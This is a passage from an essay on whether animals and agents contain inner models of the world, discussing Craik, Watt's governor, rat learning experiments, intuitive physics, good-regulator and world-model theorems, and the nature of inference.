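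Craik considered the tide predictor a model because it had "a similar relation-structure" to the tide, meaning that it worked in the same way in the respects that mattered, even though it looks nothing like a harbour. He suggested that nervous systems also model the world. An animal with a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions in its head could try out several actions, choose the best and react to dangers before they arose. He admitted that the evidence from anatomy and electrophysiology was scanty.

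Craik also saw that processes often resemble each other without either being a model of the other, as with a pool emptying and a cat's electrified fur losing its charge. The nearest thing to a model he could find in inorganic nature was a trickle of water from a mountain spring, which finds a way to the sea and smooths a channel for the larger flow behind it. But the trickle is only the first part of the stream, and it cannot test two routes and pass the results back to the rest.

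### Four conditions

Philosophers have since tried to say what Craik's trickle lacks. In 2007, William Ramsey argued that much of what neuroscientists call representation is only detection. A detector is a state that some particular condition triggers and that triggers a suitable response in turn, and Ramsey thought that this made it merely a link in a causal chain. He had more respect for inner models. The usual conditions for an inner model are roughly these:

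1. The relations among its parts correspond to relations among things in the world.
2. The system uses this correspondence.
3. The system can run the model when the thing it models is absent.
4. The model can be wrong.

Putnam's labelling of the rock showed that correspondence alone is easy to find, so what counts as a model depends largely on what it means for a system to use a correspondence. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, explain use causally. A system uses a correspondence if making it better or worse would make the system more or less successful.

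Gładziejewski and Miłkowski answer the objection that only the model's own structure causes anything by distinguishing what someone does from whether she succeeds. Suppose a misprint on a city map swaps two bridges and sends a walker the wrong way. The misprint explains why she turns left, but whether turning left makes her late also depends on the city. If builders had just moved the bridges to where the misprint shows them, the misprint would help her. Her success therefore depends on whether the map matches the city.

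Matching the environment more closely does not always make a model better. A map that showed every paving stone would be slow to use, and a statistical model that fits the random noise in past data makes worse predictions. Gigerenzer and Brighton defended heuristics on similar grounds, so leaving out detail does not distinguish a heuristic from a model.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski explain how a model can work when the thing it represents is absent by describing two people crossing a city. One knows the route well and reacts to landmarks, turning left at the church and then right at the second crossing. The other is new to the city and uses satellite navigation. The streets control what the first person does, while a stored map helps control what the second does. People can also use a digital map to plan next month's trip or consider a route they will never take, when there is no trip to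 react to.

Whether a state can be wrong depends on its function. Many things vary with temperature, as the height of the mercury in a thermometer does, without representing anything. According to Bechtel's *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, a state represents something if some user relies on it to carry information about that thing, and it misrepresents when it fails to carry that information. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, engineers install an alarm to detect radiation leaks, and there is never a leak. Every alarm is false, but each still means that there is a leak, because the alarm's function is to signal leaks.

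The table applies the four conditions to some simple cases.

| | Falling stone | Tree rings | Thermostat's metal strip | Tide predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it correspond to something? | Distance fallen matches time elapsed | Wide and narrow rings match good and bad years | Its bend matches the temperature | Its pulleys match parts of the tide |
| Does the system use the correspondence? | No, though a climber with a stopwatch can | No, though a botanist can | It uses the strip, but hardly its structure | No, though a harbour master can |
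| Can it run without its object? | No | No, though the rings outlast the years | No | Yes, it can run through next year's tides |
| Can it be wrong? | Only the climber can | Only the botanist can | Yes, if sunlight warms the strip | Yes, if the harbour silts up |

The thermostat is the disputed case. Its strip has an orderly set of shapes, since the shape for 33 degrees is closer to the shape for 34 than to the shape for 17. But Gładziejewski and Miłkowski point out that the thermostat doesn't need this order. The shape for 33 degrees could be closer to the shape for 17, as long as it still switched the heating correctly. In a real thermostat the strip closes a switch by bending, so scrambling its shapes would mean rebuilding the switch too. Even then, the rebuilt device would only need some shapes to turn the heating on and the others to turn it off. By contrast, a map with scrambled distances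 can't be used to find the shortest route.

Being able to go wrong doesn't make an inner state a model either. Some bacteria contain magnetic particles that line up with magnetic north, which leads them towards the oxygen-free water they need in their home waters. If they were moved to the other hemisphere, the same particles would lead them the wrong way. This would be a mistake in the sense that a mechanism had failed to do what it evolved to do, even though the bacteria have no model of the sea.

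The tide predictor fails only because its user is outside it. To have an internal model, an animal needs both the model and something that acts on the results. What acts on the results need not be a little man who reads the model, just as the brakes of Maynard Smith's self-driving car did not have to read the pattern on the screen.

Whether detectors represent anything is a separate question. In *Szaleństwo, a nie metoda*, Miłkowski disagrees with a claim his co-author Gładziejewski makes elsewhere, that only structural representations are genuine. If Miłkowski is right, the thermostat's strip may represent the temperature without being a model of the room.

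### Watt's steam governor

James Watt's governor kept a steam engine at a steady speed, and philosophers have argued about it since the 1990s. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each ending in a metal ball. As the spindle speeds up, the arms swing outwards and rise, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve, which slows the engine. If the engine runs too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens.

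Let θ be the angle of the arms from the vertical, *l* their length, ω the speed at which the spindle turns and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. At a steady speed, the outward effect of the spinning balances the inward effect of gravity:

ω² cos θ sin θ = (*g*/*l*) sin θ

If the arms are not hanging straight down, dividing by sin θ gives cos θ = *g*/(*l*ω²). With arms 30 centimetres long, the angle is about 34 degrees at 60 turns a minute and 47 degrees at 66. So when the speed is steady, each angle corresponds to one speed.

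In 1995, the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that the arm angle nevertheless represents nothing. He was proposing an alternative to the view of the mind as a computer, and he used the governor to show how a system could control something without representations. He pointed out that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. He added that a correlation between angle and speed would not amount to representation, and that the two are not properly correlated anyway, because the arms lag whenever the speed changes. His deepest reason was that angle and speed continuously determine each other, a relation he thought too subtle to describe as one thing standing for another.

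Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle does stand for the speed. The flywheel's speed cannot move the valve by itself. Watt added the spindle and arms to turn the speed into an angle, which the linkage can use, and anyone explaining the governor to a beginner would have to point this out. Bechtel agreed that correlation is not enough, but here the valve also uses the angle. When the arms lag, as when the spindle has just sped up from 60 turns a minute to 66 and they are still at 34 degrees, they briefly misrepresent the speed, which a theory of representation ought to allow for.

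He also saw no reason why one thing can't stand for another while the two affect each other. A compass shows a ship's heading even though the helmsman who steers by it keeps changing that heading.

Bechtel has the stronger argument, but he admits that the governor is a very simple representational system. The angle of its arms stands for the engine's speed, but it is not a model of the engine because it meets only some of the conditions for one. The arms have to rise as the speed increases, because if they sank at some higher speeds the valve would open when it should close. In that sense the governor uses an ordered correspondence, and it can be wrong. But the arms cannot do anything useful without the engine. If the belt that drives the spindle broke, the arms would fall as if the engine had stopped, the valve would open wide and the engine would race. The governor also cannot predict what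 would happen if the engine's load doubled.

Van Gelder contrasted Watt's device with an imaginary computational governor, which measures the flywheel's speed and compares it with the desired speed. If they differ, it measures the steam pressure, calculates how much the pressure should change and how far to move the valve, moves the valve and starts again. This device comes closer to having a model, because its calculations depend on how pressure affects speed. If it stored that relation, it could in principle compare valve settings before trying any of them. An observer who saw only the engine running steadily could not tell which governor the engine had.

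Chemero and Eck question how much weight a theory of representation should put on separation from the thing represented. They use examples from the theory of coupled oscillators to find inconsistencies in a view that makes this separation crucial, and look for a way to reconcile coupling with absence. Tapping along to a song combines the two. The song guides the tapping while it plays, but if the sound cuts out for two beats, most people keep tapping and are still roughly in time when it comes back. So it seems sensible to treat the ability to run without the object as a matter of degree, and to ask how long a system can carry on and how many alternatives it can explore. Planning a holiday takes much more of this ability than tapping through a short silence.

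### Separating models from habits in rats

A rat that runs straight through a maze to its food might know where the food is, or it might just have a habit of turning left at one point and right at another. Both explanations predict the same run, but they predict different behavior when something changes and the rat has to use what it learned for a new purpose.

In 1930, the American psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran three groups of rats through a maze once a day for 17 days. The first group found food at the end every day, and their errors fell steadily. The second never found food and improved only slightly. The third found food every day, but only from day 11. Macmillan's *Latent Learning* describes how this third group improved dramatically on day 12. They did as well that day as the rats that had found food from the start, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of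 a maze*.

According to one theory at the time, rewards strengthen the responses that lead to them. If so, one meal should have made only a small difference, as it did for the rats that got food from the start. The rats that went ten days without a reward must have learned something useful in that time, and the food gave them a reason to use it. Psychologists call this latent learning.

Tolman and Honzik's conclusion that the rats had learned the maze's layout goes somewhat beyond these results. A rat that had learned what comes after each turn, including which turns lead to a blind alley, would also improve suddenly once it had a reason to reach the end. It would have expectations it could put to a new use, which is much of what Craik wanted from a model. But it wouldn't need to know how far apart two corridors are, or that one is north of the other.

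Many readers take Tolman's famous later article, "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men", as a break with behaviourism, the school that explained behaviour without reference to inner representations. Delmore argues in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* that Tolman was instead continuing a dispute among behaviourists. If Delmore is right, the word "map" in Tolman's title is weak evidence about what he thought was in the rat's head.

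In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson devised a test that changes the value of a food after a rat has learned how to get it. They trained rats to press a lever for one kind of pellet and gave them another kind for free. They then made some rats ill after eating the pellet they had worked for, and others ill after eating the free pellet, so that each group became averse to one kind. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again but gave them no pellets.

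The rats that had become averse to the pellets they had worked for pressed the lever less than the others. They had never received a pellet they disliked after pressing, so they could not have learned to press less from the result. If they had been pressing purely out of habit, they would have kept pressing as much as the others. They seem to have combined the knowledge that pressing produces this pellet with the knowledge that the pellet is now bad.

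The effect can disappear with practice. Adams reported in 1982 that rats pressed less after devaluation if they had earned 100 pellets, but not if they had earned 500. A rat might therefore act on an expectation early in training and out of habit later. This change has been harder to produce in people. Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts in 2018, so practice may not always turn expectations into habits.

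The rat at the lever needs only a very small model, with a single link between pressing the lever and getting a pellet. The rat can still use this link when no pellet is present, and the link can be wrong, for instance if the experimenter has changed what the lever delivers.

### Paths through the hippocampus

Recordings from the hippocampus, a brain area involved in memory and navigation, provide evidence of a richer model. Many cells there, called place cells, each fire when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for nearby places tend to fire together, so the pattern of joint firing corresponds to the distances between places. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski use this as their main example of an inner map. They also note that place cells can fire in sequences while the rat is asleep or planning a route, when it is not visiting those places.

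Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster studied such sequences in an experiment published in 2013. Their rats searched for liquid chocolate in an open arena 2 metres square, with 36 small wells in the floor. The rats alternated between looking for chocolate in an unpredictable well and returning to a "home" well, which changed only from one day to the next. Pfeiffer and Foster recorded up to 250 hippocampal cells at once.

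When a rat paused before setting off, its place cells often fired in a rapid sequence that traced a path across the arena from the rat's position. Before trips home, these paths tended to lead to the home well. They also matched the route the rat was about to take, even when it had not gone home from that spot before. A rat that had only memorised routes would have had no route home from a new spot to replay.

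This is good evidence that the hippocampus can run ahead of events, but weaker evidence that the rat uses the sequence to choose its route. Another part of the brain might determine the route, with the sequence merely reflecting that choice. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski imagine an experiment that would help to test this. Researchers would distort the joint activity of the place cells while the rat was in a familiar maze, and see whether it became worse at finding food in proportion to the distortion. They could then check the result by rebuilding the maze to fit the distorted map, since the account implies that the rat should do well again.

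Nobody has carried out that full test, but a simpler experiment in mice supports the same conclusion. In 2020, Nick Robinson and colleagues used light to activate small numbers of place cells while mice ran along a virtual track to a place where they could lick for a reward. Activating cells for important places on the track changed the mice's behaviour, so at least some place-cell activity helps control what a mouse does. However, activating a few cells is a much smaller change than redrawing a map.

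### Simulation and rules in human physics

People also have to predict physical events, such as whether a stack of plates will topple. Psychologists disagree about whether people do this by running an inner simulation or by applying simple rules.

A simulation, in this sense, goes through intermediate steps that correspond to stages of the real event. Not every calculation that gets the right answer does this. For example, a computer can turn a drawing a quarter of the way round by replacing each point (x, y) with (−y, x). The point (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3) in one step, and the computer never represents the drawing turned an eighth of the way. In 1971, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler found that the time people take to compare two drawings of an object rises in proportion to the angle by which one is rotated from the other, as one would expect if they were turning the object in their minds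 at a steady speed.

Simulations and rules tend to go wrong in different ways. *Integrating heuristic and simulation-based reasoning in intuitive physics* (Smith, Battaglia and Tenenbaum) discusses a finding that people call a stable tower of blocks unstable more often than they call an unstable one stable. Simulation could produce this bias without a rule such as "tall towers fall". Anyone simulating a tower will be slightly wrong about where the blocks are, and a small mistake is more likely to make a stable tower fall in the simulation than to make an unstable one stand. A rule can work with very little information. A shopper knows that the groceries will stay in the bag on the way home without knowing what they are or how they are arranged, which a simulation would need to specify.

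Smith and colleagues suggest that people choose between the two by weighing the value of a good answer against the effort of finding it. For a strategy S and a problem P, the value of using the strategy is the expected value of

U(S, P) − C(S, P)

where U is what the answer is worth and C is the cost of getting it. Suppose a correct answer is worth 100 points and a wrong one nothing. A rule that is right 80 per cent of the time and costs 5 points has an expected value of 75. A simulation that is right 95 per cent of the time and costs 25 has an expected value of 70, so it is better to use the rule. If a correct answer is worth 200 points, the values are 155 and 165, and it is better to simulate.

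In five experiments, Smith and colleagues asked people whether a balance beam would tip and which way. A mixture of simulation and rules could explain the answers, but neither could alone. The mixture changed with the kinds of beam people encountered, as we would expect if they were adjusting their strategy to the problems.

In a 2025 experiment, reported in *A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics*, Li, Ma and colleagues looked for the point at which people switch. They showed students pictures of an upright cup containing marbles and asked how far it would have to tilt before a marble fell out. They varied the shape of the cup, the shape and size of the marbles, and whether the cup was full or half full, which made 54 combinations. Students answered by moving a slider between 0 and 135 degrees, and the researchers analysed answers from 42 students.

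The students overestimated the angle by an average of 7.8 degrees when the marbles would fall out at less than about 65 degrees, and underestimated it by an average of 9.9 degrees when the correct angle was larger. The researchers compared these answers with two models. One simulated the tilting cup 30 times, with small random errors in the marbles' positions, and averaged the results. The other estimated the angle from a weighted sum of the four features, without simulating the tilt.

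The simulation matched the students' answers well at small angles, but the weighted sum matched them better at large ones. The best combination switched from the simulation to the weighted sum at 68.2 degrees.

| Model | Correlation with people's answers | Typical difference from people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact physics | 0.743 | 14.5 degrees |
| Simulation with random errors | 0.772 | 17.5 degrees |
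| Weighted sum of features | 0.733 | 12.1 degrees |
| Simulation, then weighted sum | 0.834 | 10.0 degrees |

Li and colleagues conclude that people simulate short events and turn to a heuristic when the simulation would take too long. The results fit this conclusion, but a simpler explanation is that people who are unsure often give answers too close to the middle of a scale, so they overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. The middle of this slider was 67.5 degrees, almost exactly where the switch seemed to occur. This bias would not fully explain how well each model fits, but it could produce the change from overestimates to underestimates without any change of strategy.

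The researchers also did not measure how long anyone spent simulating. They assumed that people tilt the cup in their minds at a constant speed, so that a larger angle takes longer. They fitted the combined model to all the data instead of testing it on cups left out of the fitting. Changing the range of the slider would be an easy check. If the switch moved with the middle of the scale, it would have little to do with the effort of simulation. Measuring response times would help too, since they should rise with the angle while people are simulating and then level off or drop.

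Older evidence suggests that one person can use either method on the same problem. Smith and colleagues cite work by Daniel Schwartz and Tamara Black on pouring water from cups. People usually make systematic mistakes about how far a cup must tilt, but their answers become nearly accurate if they imagine tilting it before they answer. They could already simulate the cup but didn't do so until someone prompted them.

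### Heuristics without models

A person who estimates the pouring angle from how full the cup is may be following a heuristic without running any model of the marbles. The same is true of a fielder who keeps the tangent of his gaze angle rising steadily. He may well have a model of the field that includes the fence behind him, but the rule for catching the ball does not use that model.

Two animals with the same model may still follow different rules. A rat with a good map of a maze might compare every route to the food, or it might consider only those that start in roughly the right direction and take the first that is short enough. The second method is a heuristic for using a model. So an experiment showing that an animal has a map doesn't show how the animal chooses a route.

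The ant that measures a crack in a rock is a harder case, because its scent trail has some of the features of a model. The trail remains between visits, the number of crossings corresponds to the size of the crack, and the trail can mislead the ant. But the trail is on the floor of the crack, and the ant can use it only by walking there again. If a stone blocked half the floor, the ant could not work out from the old trail how much room was left and would have to measure again.

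## Whether a capable agent must contain a model

An ant can judge nests with a scent trail that is useless for planning, and a fielder can catch balls with a rule that uses little of what he knows about the field. These cases suggest that an animal can succeed without a model of its surroundings. Yet several mathematical results appear to prove that anything good enough at controlling its surroundings must contain a model of them. How much each result proves depends on its definition of a model and the level of success it applies to.

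### The good regulator theorem

The best-known of these results comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) concluded that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment if it is to keep its owner alive successfully and efficiently. Scientists had often suggested that brains form such models, but Conant and Ashby thought they had shown this to be necessary.

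In their theorem, a system's state and a regulator's response together determine the outcome. A good regulator makes the outcomes vary as little as possible. The measure of variation is entropy, which is zero if the outcome is always the same and rises as outcomes spread out.

Suppose a gardener looks after a greenhouse where the weather is equally likely to be freezing, mild or hot. The right response is to heat the greenhouse on freezing days, do nothing on mild days and open the vents on hot days. If her only mistake is that she doesn't heat it on half of the freezing days, the plants are comfortable five days out of six and cold on the sixth, so the entropy of their condition is 0.65 bits. If she always heats it on freezing days, the entropy is zero.

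The proof generalises this. If a regulator responds to the same situation in several ways with different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by always using the response with the more common outcome. If the responses all lead to the same outcome, varying them achieves nothing, and Conant and Ashby called such a regulator unnecessarily complex. So the simplest of the best regulators always responds to the same situation in the same way.

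That is all the theorem proves. Conant and Ashby called the regulator a model because its responses are a mapping from the states of the system, but a list pairing three kinds of weather with three responses is enough for such a mapping. The mapping can even assign the same response to every state. Suppose a cellar stays at 12 degrees in any weather as long as the door is shut. The best caretaker always keeps it shut, and doesn't need to know anything about the weather to do so. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) points out that a good regulator may respond identically to everything, and that it makes little sense to call this a model. The essay also repeats an example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350 degrees Fahrenheit. This thermostat does well by the theorem's measure because the room's temperature has very low entropy.

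John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, looked for conditions under which a regulator would need a model in a fuller sense. Suppose a farmer looks at the sky in the morning but learns only at noon which job she has to decide about. Some jobs are worth starting if the chance of rain is below 50 per cent, others only if it is below 20 per cent. If she remembered both a 30 per cent chance and a 60 per cent chance as "cloudy", she would sometimes choose wrongly. With a wide enough range of possible jobs, she has to remember the probability itself. If she also needs to remember as little as possible, she should remember nothing else about the sky.

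Wentworth's regulator needs a model because it must store information before it is given the task that the information will be used for. But if the ant only has to decide whether a crack is big enough, it needs to remember just whether the crack is above or below the threshold size.

### Reading beliefs into a thermostat

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, kept the claim that every good regulator has a model but changed what having a model means. On their account, an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently as it receives new input.

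Suppose, for example, that a room warms by one degree a minute when the heating is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. A thermostat turns the heating on at 19 degrees, turns it off at 21 and leaves it unchanged at 20, so the temperature goes 19, 20, 21, 20, 19 and so on. The thermostat is in its "on" state only at 19 or 20 degrees, and in its "off" state only at 20 or 21. An observer can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21.

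These beliefs change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who thought the room was at 19 or 20 would expect it to be at 20 or 21 after a minute of heating. If the sensor then showed 21, she would conclude that the room was at 21. The thermostat switches to "off", which stands for "20 or 21". That is vaguer than her conclusion but consistent with it, and Virgo and colleagues allow a regulator to lose information in this way.

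In general, if a regulator can keep things in an acceptable range, there is some set of combined regulator and environment states that the two never leave once they are in it. An observer finds what the regulator "believes" in a given state by listing the environment states that are paired with it in that set. Virgo and colleagues proved that the regulator keeps to the set if and only if these beliefs update consistently and always imply that its goal is met.

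The model depends partly on the observer, who has to choose what counts as the regulator, what goal it has, and which of the possible sets to use. Virgo and colleagues say that the resulting beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the system. But not every interpretation fits. If an electrician rewired the thermostat to heat at 21 degrees and cool at 19, the room would soon leave that range, and nobody could interpret the thermostat as successfully keeping it there.

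A bigger problem is that the beliefs only restate the fact that the thermostat and the room stay within a certain set of states, so they cannot explain why the thermostat succeeds. Virgo and colleagues accept that some of these models are trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so the belief they assign to it never changes, however complicated the building around it, whereas a detective's beliefs change with each clue. Virgo and colleagues think the difference lies in how closely a system's inner states are intertwined with its environment, but they do not yet have a way to measure this. Their theorem therefore does not distinguish a detective from a doorstop, or an animal with a map from one with a simple feedback rule.

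### Stones and the free-energy principle

The theorem also covers things that regulate themselves, such as an animal that keeps its body temperature steady. If we count survival as a goal, a stone on a beach also regulates itself until the waves wear it away. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle leads to a similar result. It concerns things that persist and have a boundary, called a Markov blanket, between inside and outside. Once we know the state of the boundary, we learn nothing more about the inside by knowing the outside. Friston argues that, given some further assumptions, the inner states of such a thing change as if they were inferring what is outside. For example, a stone's interior warms when the sun heats its surface, so we could describe its inner temperature as an estimate of the weather.

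Virgo and colleagues began their work partly to understand one version of this argument. They see a resemblance to their own theorem but do not know whether the two are exactly connected. One of them, Manuel Baltieri, also co-wrote *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), in which Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues criticised Friston's followers for confusing two uses of Markov blankets. In the first, a scientist uses the blanket as a tool for drawing inferences about a stone. The second treats the blanket as a physical boundary and claims that the stone itself draws inferences about the world beyond it. Bruineberg and colleagues argued that this second use needs philosophical premises that the success of the mathematics cannot supply.

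Defenders of the principle agree that stones and animals differ. In 2018, Michael Kirchhoff, Friston and others distinguished "mere" active inference, which they attributed even to coupled pendulums, from the "adaptive" kind found in organisms that can anticipate the consequences of their actions. In 2023, Friston and colleagues separated inert things from active ones, and described a further "strange" kind that can be interpreted as inferring its own actions. These distinctions are sensible, but they imply that the animal differs in its ability to anticipate, which Craik had already required of a model, and that we learn very little from its persistence.

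### Recovering a model from choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered agents that can pursue many different goals on request, including goals with many steps. This is a much stronger requirement than persistence or success at a single task. They defined a world model as an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities, the chances that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. They proved that anyone who knows how such an agent would choose can work out these probabilities.

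Their proof makes several assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in.
- The probabilities do not change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent has at least two possible actions and never chooses at random.
- For every goal of up to *n* steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1, for instance, it does at least 90 per cent as well as a perfect agent.

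The method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose a robot can pull a lever that sometimes releases a ball, and we want to know how often. We tell it either to press a red button and then get a ball from at most *r* of its next ten pulls, or to press a blue button and then get a ball from more than *r* of them. It must choose before the first pull. If the lever works 30 per cent of the time, its chances of success are as follows.

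| *r* | Chance of success after red | Chance of success after blue | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Blue |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Blue |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Red |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Red |

A perfect robot switches from blue to red when *r* reaches 3. Someone who knew only this could infer that the lever works between about 26 and 36 per cent of the time. With 100 pulls instead of ten, a switch at 30 would narrow the range to 29.6 to 30.6 per cent. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and result gives the whole world model.

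An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, so its choices give a less exact estimate. If *p* is the true probability, the error is at most

√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a probability of 0.3 and goals of 101 steps, the error is at most 0.068 if δ is 0.1 and 0.092 if δ is 0.5. For goals of 10,001 steps, these limits fall to about 0.007 and 0.009. So an agent that often fails must still make choices that reflect the world accurately, provided that it achieves some fixed fraction of the best possible success rate on very long goals.

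Richens and colleagues also tried a version of the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem does not apply to agents that care only about the immediate result. If one lever works 90 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent, such an agent should pull the first, and it should do the same if the chances are 5 and 2 per cent. Its choices can show which lever is better, but not how good either is. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the size of any single transition probability. Longer goals can reveal it because they set the unknown chance against a known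 number, such as three balls in ten pulls.

The theorem also depends on the assumption that the agent never chooses at random. A robot that tossed a coin between red and blue would always do at least half as well as a perfect one, and we could learn nothing about the lever from its choices. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) therefore extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random, but only if δ is below one half.

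Cifuentes's extension also covers agents that cannot fully see their surroundings. After its first choice, such an agent can do as well as possible by moving completely at random, because the goals have no time limit and it will eventually stumble on the lever often enough. It has to be right only about which goal is more likely, and it may never find out whether it succeeded. Cifuentes notes that if the goals concerned what the agent observes instead of the true state of the world, a perfect agent might not need to know the underlying world at all. Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* shows that an agent must still encode a model that predicts its observations if it is optimal on a rich enough set of goals and its environment can be reset.

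The tasks also determine how much of the world the agent has to model. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proved that an agent that does well on average must keep track of the distinctions its tasks test, but no theorem can show that it must track any others. Suppose a rat reaches the same junction from the east or the west equally often. Food is on the left 90 per cent of the time if the rat came from the east, and on the right 90 per cent of the time if it came from the west. If the rat ignores where it came from, it will find food only half the time on average. To do better, it needs some trace of where it came from, but not a map of the maze. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, similarly argue for partial models, which predict well only for the states and actions that matter to what a user wants done.

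### Whether the agent uses the model

An observer might be able to recover a model from an agent's choices even if the agent never consults one. Richens and colleagues state that they proved the model exists in the agent's policy, meaning its complete set of dispositions to choose, and not that the agent uses it to plan. They also aimed to recover the true probabilities, rather than whatever picture of the world produces the agent's actions.

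Imagine a robot whose designer has worked out the best button for every value of *r* and stored the answers in a list. We could find the lever's success rate from this robot's choices, just as we could with a robot that estimates the rate and does the arithmetic. The robot with the list does not predict anything. Its list contains information about the lever, and the robot's success depends on that information being right, but only the designer used a success rate to work out what to do.

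A complete list of this kind would be impractically large, like Block's table of replies. According to Cifuentes, the number of goals covered by the original theorem grows doubly exponentially with their length. But the proof uses only a small set of simple goals, which a short list could cover.

To find out whether a robot uses an estimate, we could look for an inner state that seems to store it and change that state from 30 to 60 per cent. If the robot uses the estimate, it should switch from blue to red when *r* reaches 6 instead of 3. Its choices for 3, 4 and 5 should all change at once, and so should some of its choices about other goals that involve the lever. If the robot uses the list instead, changing one entry would alter only one choice. Evans and Davies wanted this kind of evidence for tacit knowledge, and a record of the robot's choices cannot provide it.

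An agent that uses its model may still be following a heuristic. A robot might remember that three of its last ten pulls on a lever released a ball, expect about the same again and choose its button accordingly. This method is quick, ignores almost everything about the lever and usually works. It also stores a success rate that the robot can use for many different goals. By contrast, a dog that catches a ball by keeping the ball's image on a straight line has shown competence at one task, and none of these theorems implies that the dog has a model of the ball's flight.

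### Making the model part of the definition

One can also make modelling part of the definition of an agent. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, require an agent to build a model of its world, use it to compare the likely results of different actions, and be able to reliably choose the best one. In their example, someone is deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus. There is an 80 per cent chance of rain, getting wet is worth −10 and the exercise is worth 5. Walking is therefore worth −5 in the rain and 5 otherwise, so its expected value is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3. She should take the bus if its expected value is higher.

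Adlam and colleagues asked whether a purely quantum system could do this. They argued that to compare actions, an agent must copy its model and try a different action on each copy. Quantum theory forbids perfect copying of an unknown quantum state, so they concluded that agents need parts that behave classically.

Adlam and colleagues' definition of agency excludes thermostats, whereas Virgo and colleagues' theorem lets an observer attribute a model to a doorstop. Adlam and colleagues do not claim that theirs is the only useful concept of agency, and it is reasonable for their purpose, which was to capture what people do when they deliberate. But it cannot show that an animal needs a model to succeed, because an animal that succeeds without one is not an agent under the definition.

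To support the definition, they cite Richens and colleagues and argue that a system that chooses well across a wide range of circumstances must be modelling its environment as it chooses. This claim goes further than Richens and colleagues' proof, which leaves open how the agent arrives at its choices. Determining whether a particular animal meets the definition takes experiments such as Adams and Dickinson's, because a rat that presses a lever out of habit does just as well as one that expects a pellet, as long as the pellets are good.

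## What makes an inner process reasoning

A rat that presses a lever less after its pellets have made it ill seems to be acting on an expectation, but whether it is reasoning is a separate question. Philosophers usually approach that question through inference, in which someone comes to accept one thing because she accepts others, and they disagree mostly about what "because" means here.

One thought can cause another without any inference. Siegel's *Inference without Reckoning* describes someone who notices at dusk that the sky is growing dark, which reminds her that she needs to buy lightbulbs. She is reminded because she associates darkness with light, not because she infers from the dark sky that she is short of lightbulbs. A thought about a dark cellar could have reminded her just as well. If she instead flicks a switch, nothing happens, and she infers that the bulb has burned out, news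 of a power cut would give her a reason to change her mind.

One thought can cause another without inference, even when the causal chain is short. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, borrows an example of a roundabout chain from Alvin Plantinga. A man sees Aline, drops his coffee, stains his shirt and comes to believe that his shirt is stained. His belief that he sees Aline helped to cause his belief about the shirt, but he did not infer one from the other. For a shorter chain, Boghossian describes a depressive who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", immediately thinks that there is so much suffering in the world. Siegel replies that the depressive may well be inferring something, for instance if he thinks of his own fun as an anomaly. Her lightbulb example is a clearer case of a short chain without inference.

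### Taking one thing to support another

Boghossian thought that the depressive has no view about how his two thoughts are related. He proposed that a thinker infers only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion and draws the conclusion because of that. He called this the Taking Condition and adapted it from a remark by the logician Gottlob Frege. His main example is a woman who remembers on waking that it rained in the night. She knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, so she concludes that they are wet and chooses her shoes accordingly. She would still be reasoning if she were wrong about the rain or about what follows from it, since people can reason badly.

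Boghossian defended the condition partly on the grounds that inferring is something a person does, with the aim of finding out what follows from what she believes. Searle's example of conscious long division fits this description well. Boghossian also thought that the condition explains some puzzling facts. A mathematician who learns that her premises only make her conclusion likely will be upset, while a scientist may not mind, because the two took their premises to give different kinds of support. An ordinary person cannot infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic, even though it follows from them, because she cannot see that it does without a proof.

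### The Tortoise and Achilles

The condition seems to require an extra belief, that the premises support the conclusion. Lewis Carroll had shown in 1895 what goes wrong if that belief is just another premise. In his dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. The Tortoise accepts A, that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and B, that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing.
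2. He does not yet accept Z, that the two sides are equal to each other, and he challenges Achilles to make him accept it.
3. Achilles asks him to accept C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees, and Achilles writes C down.
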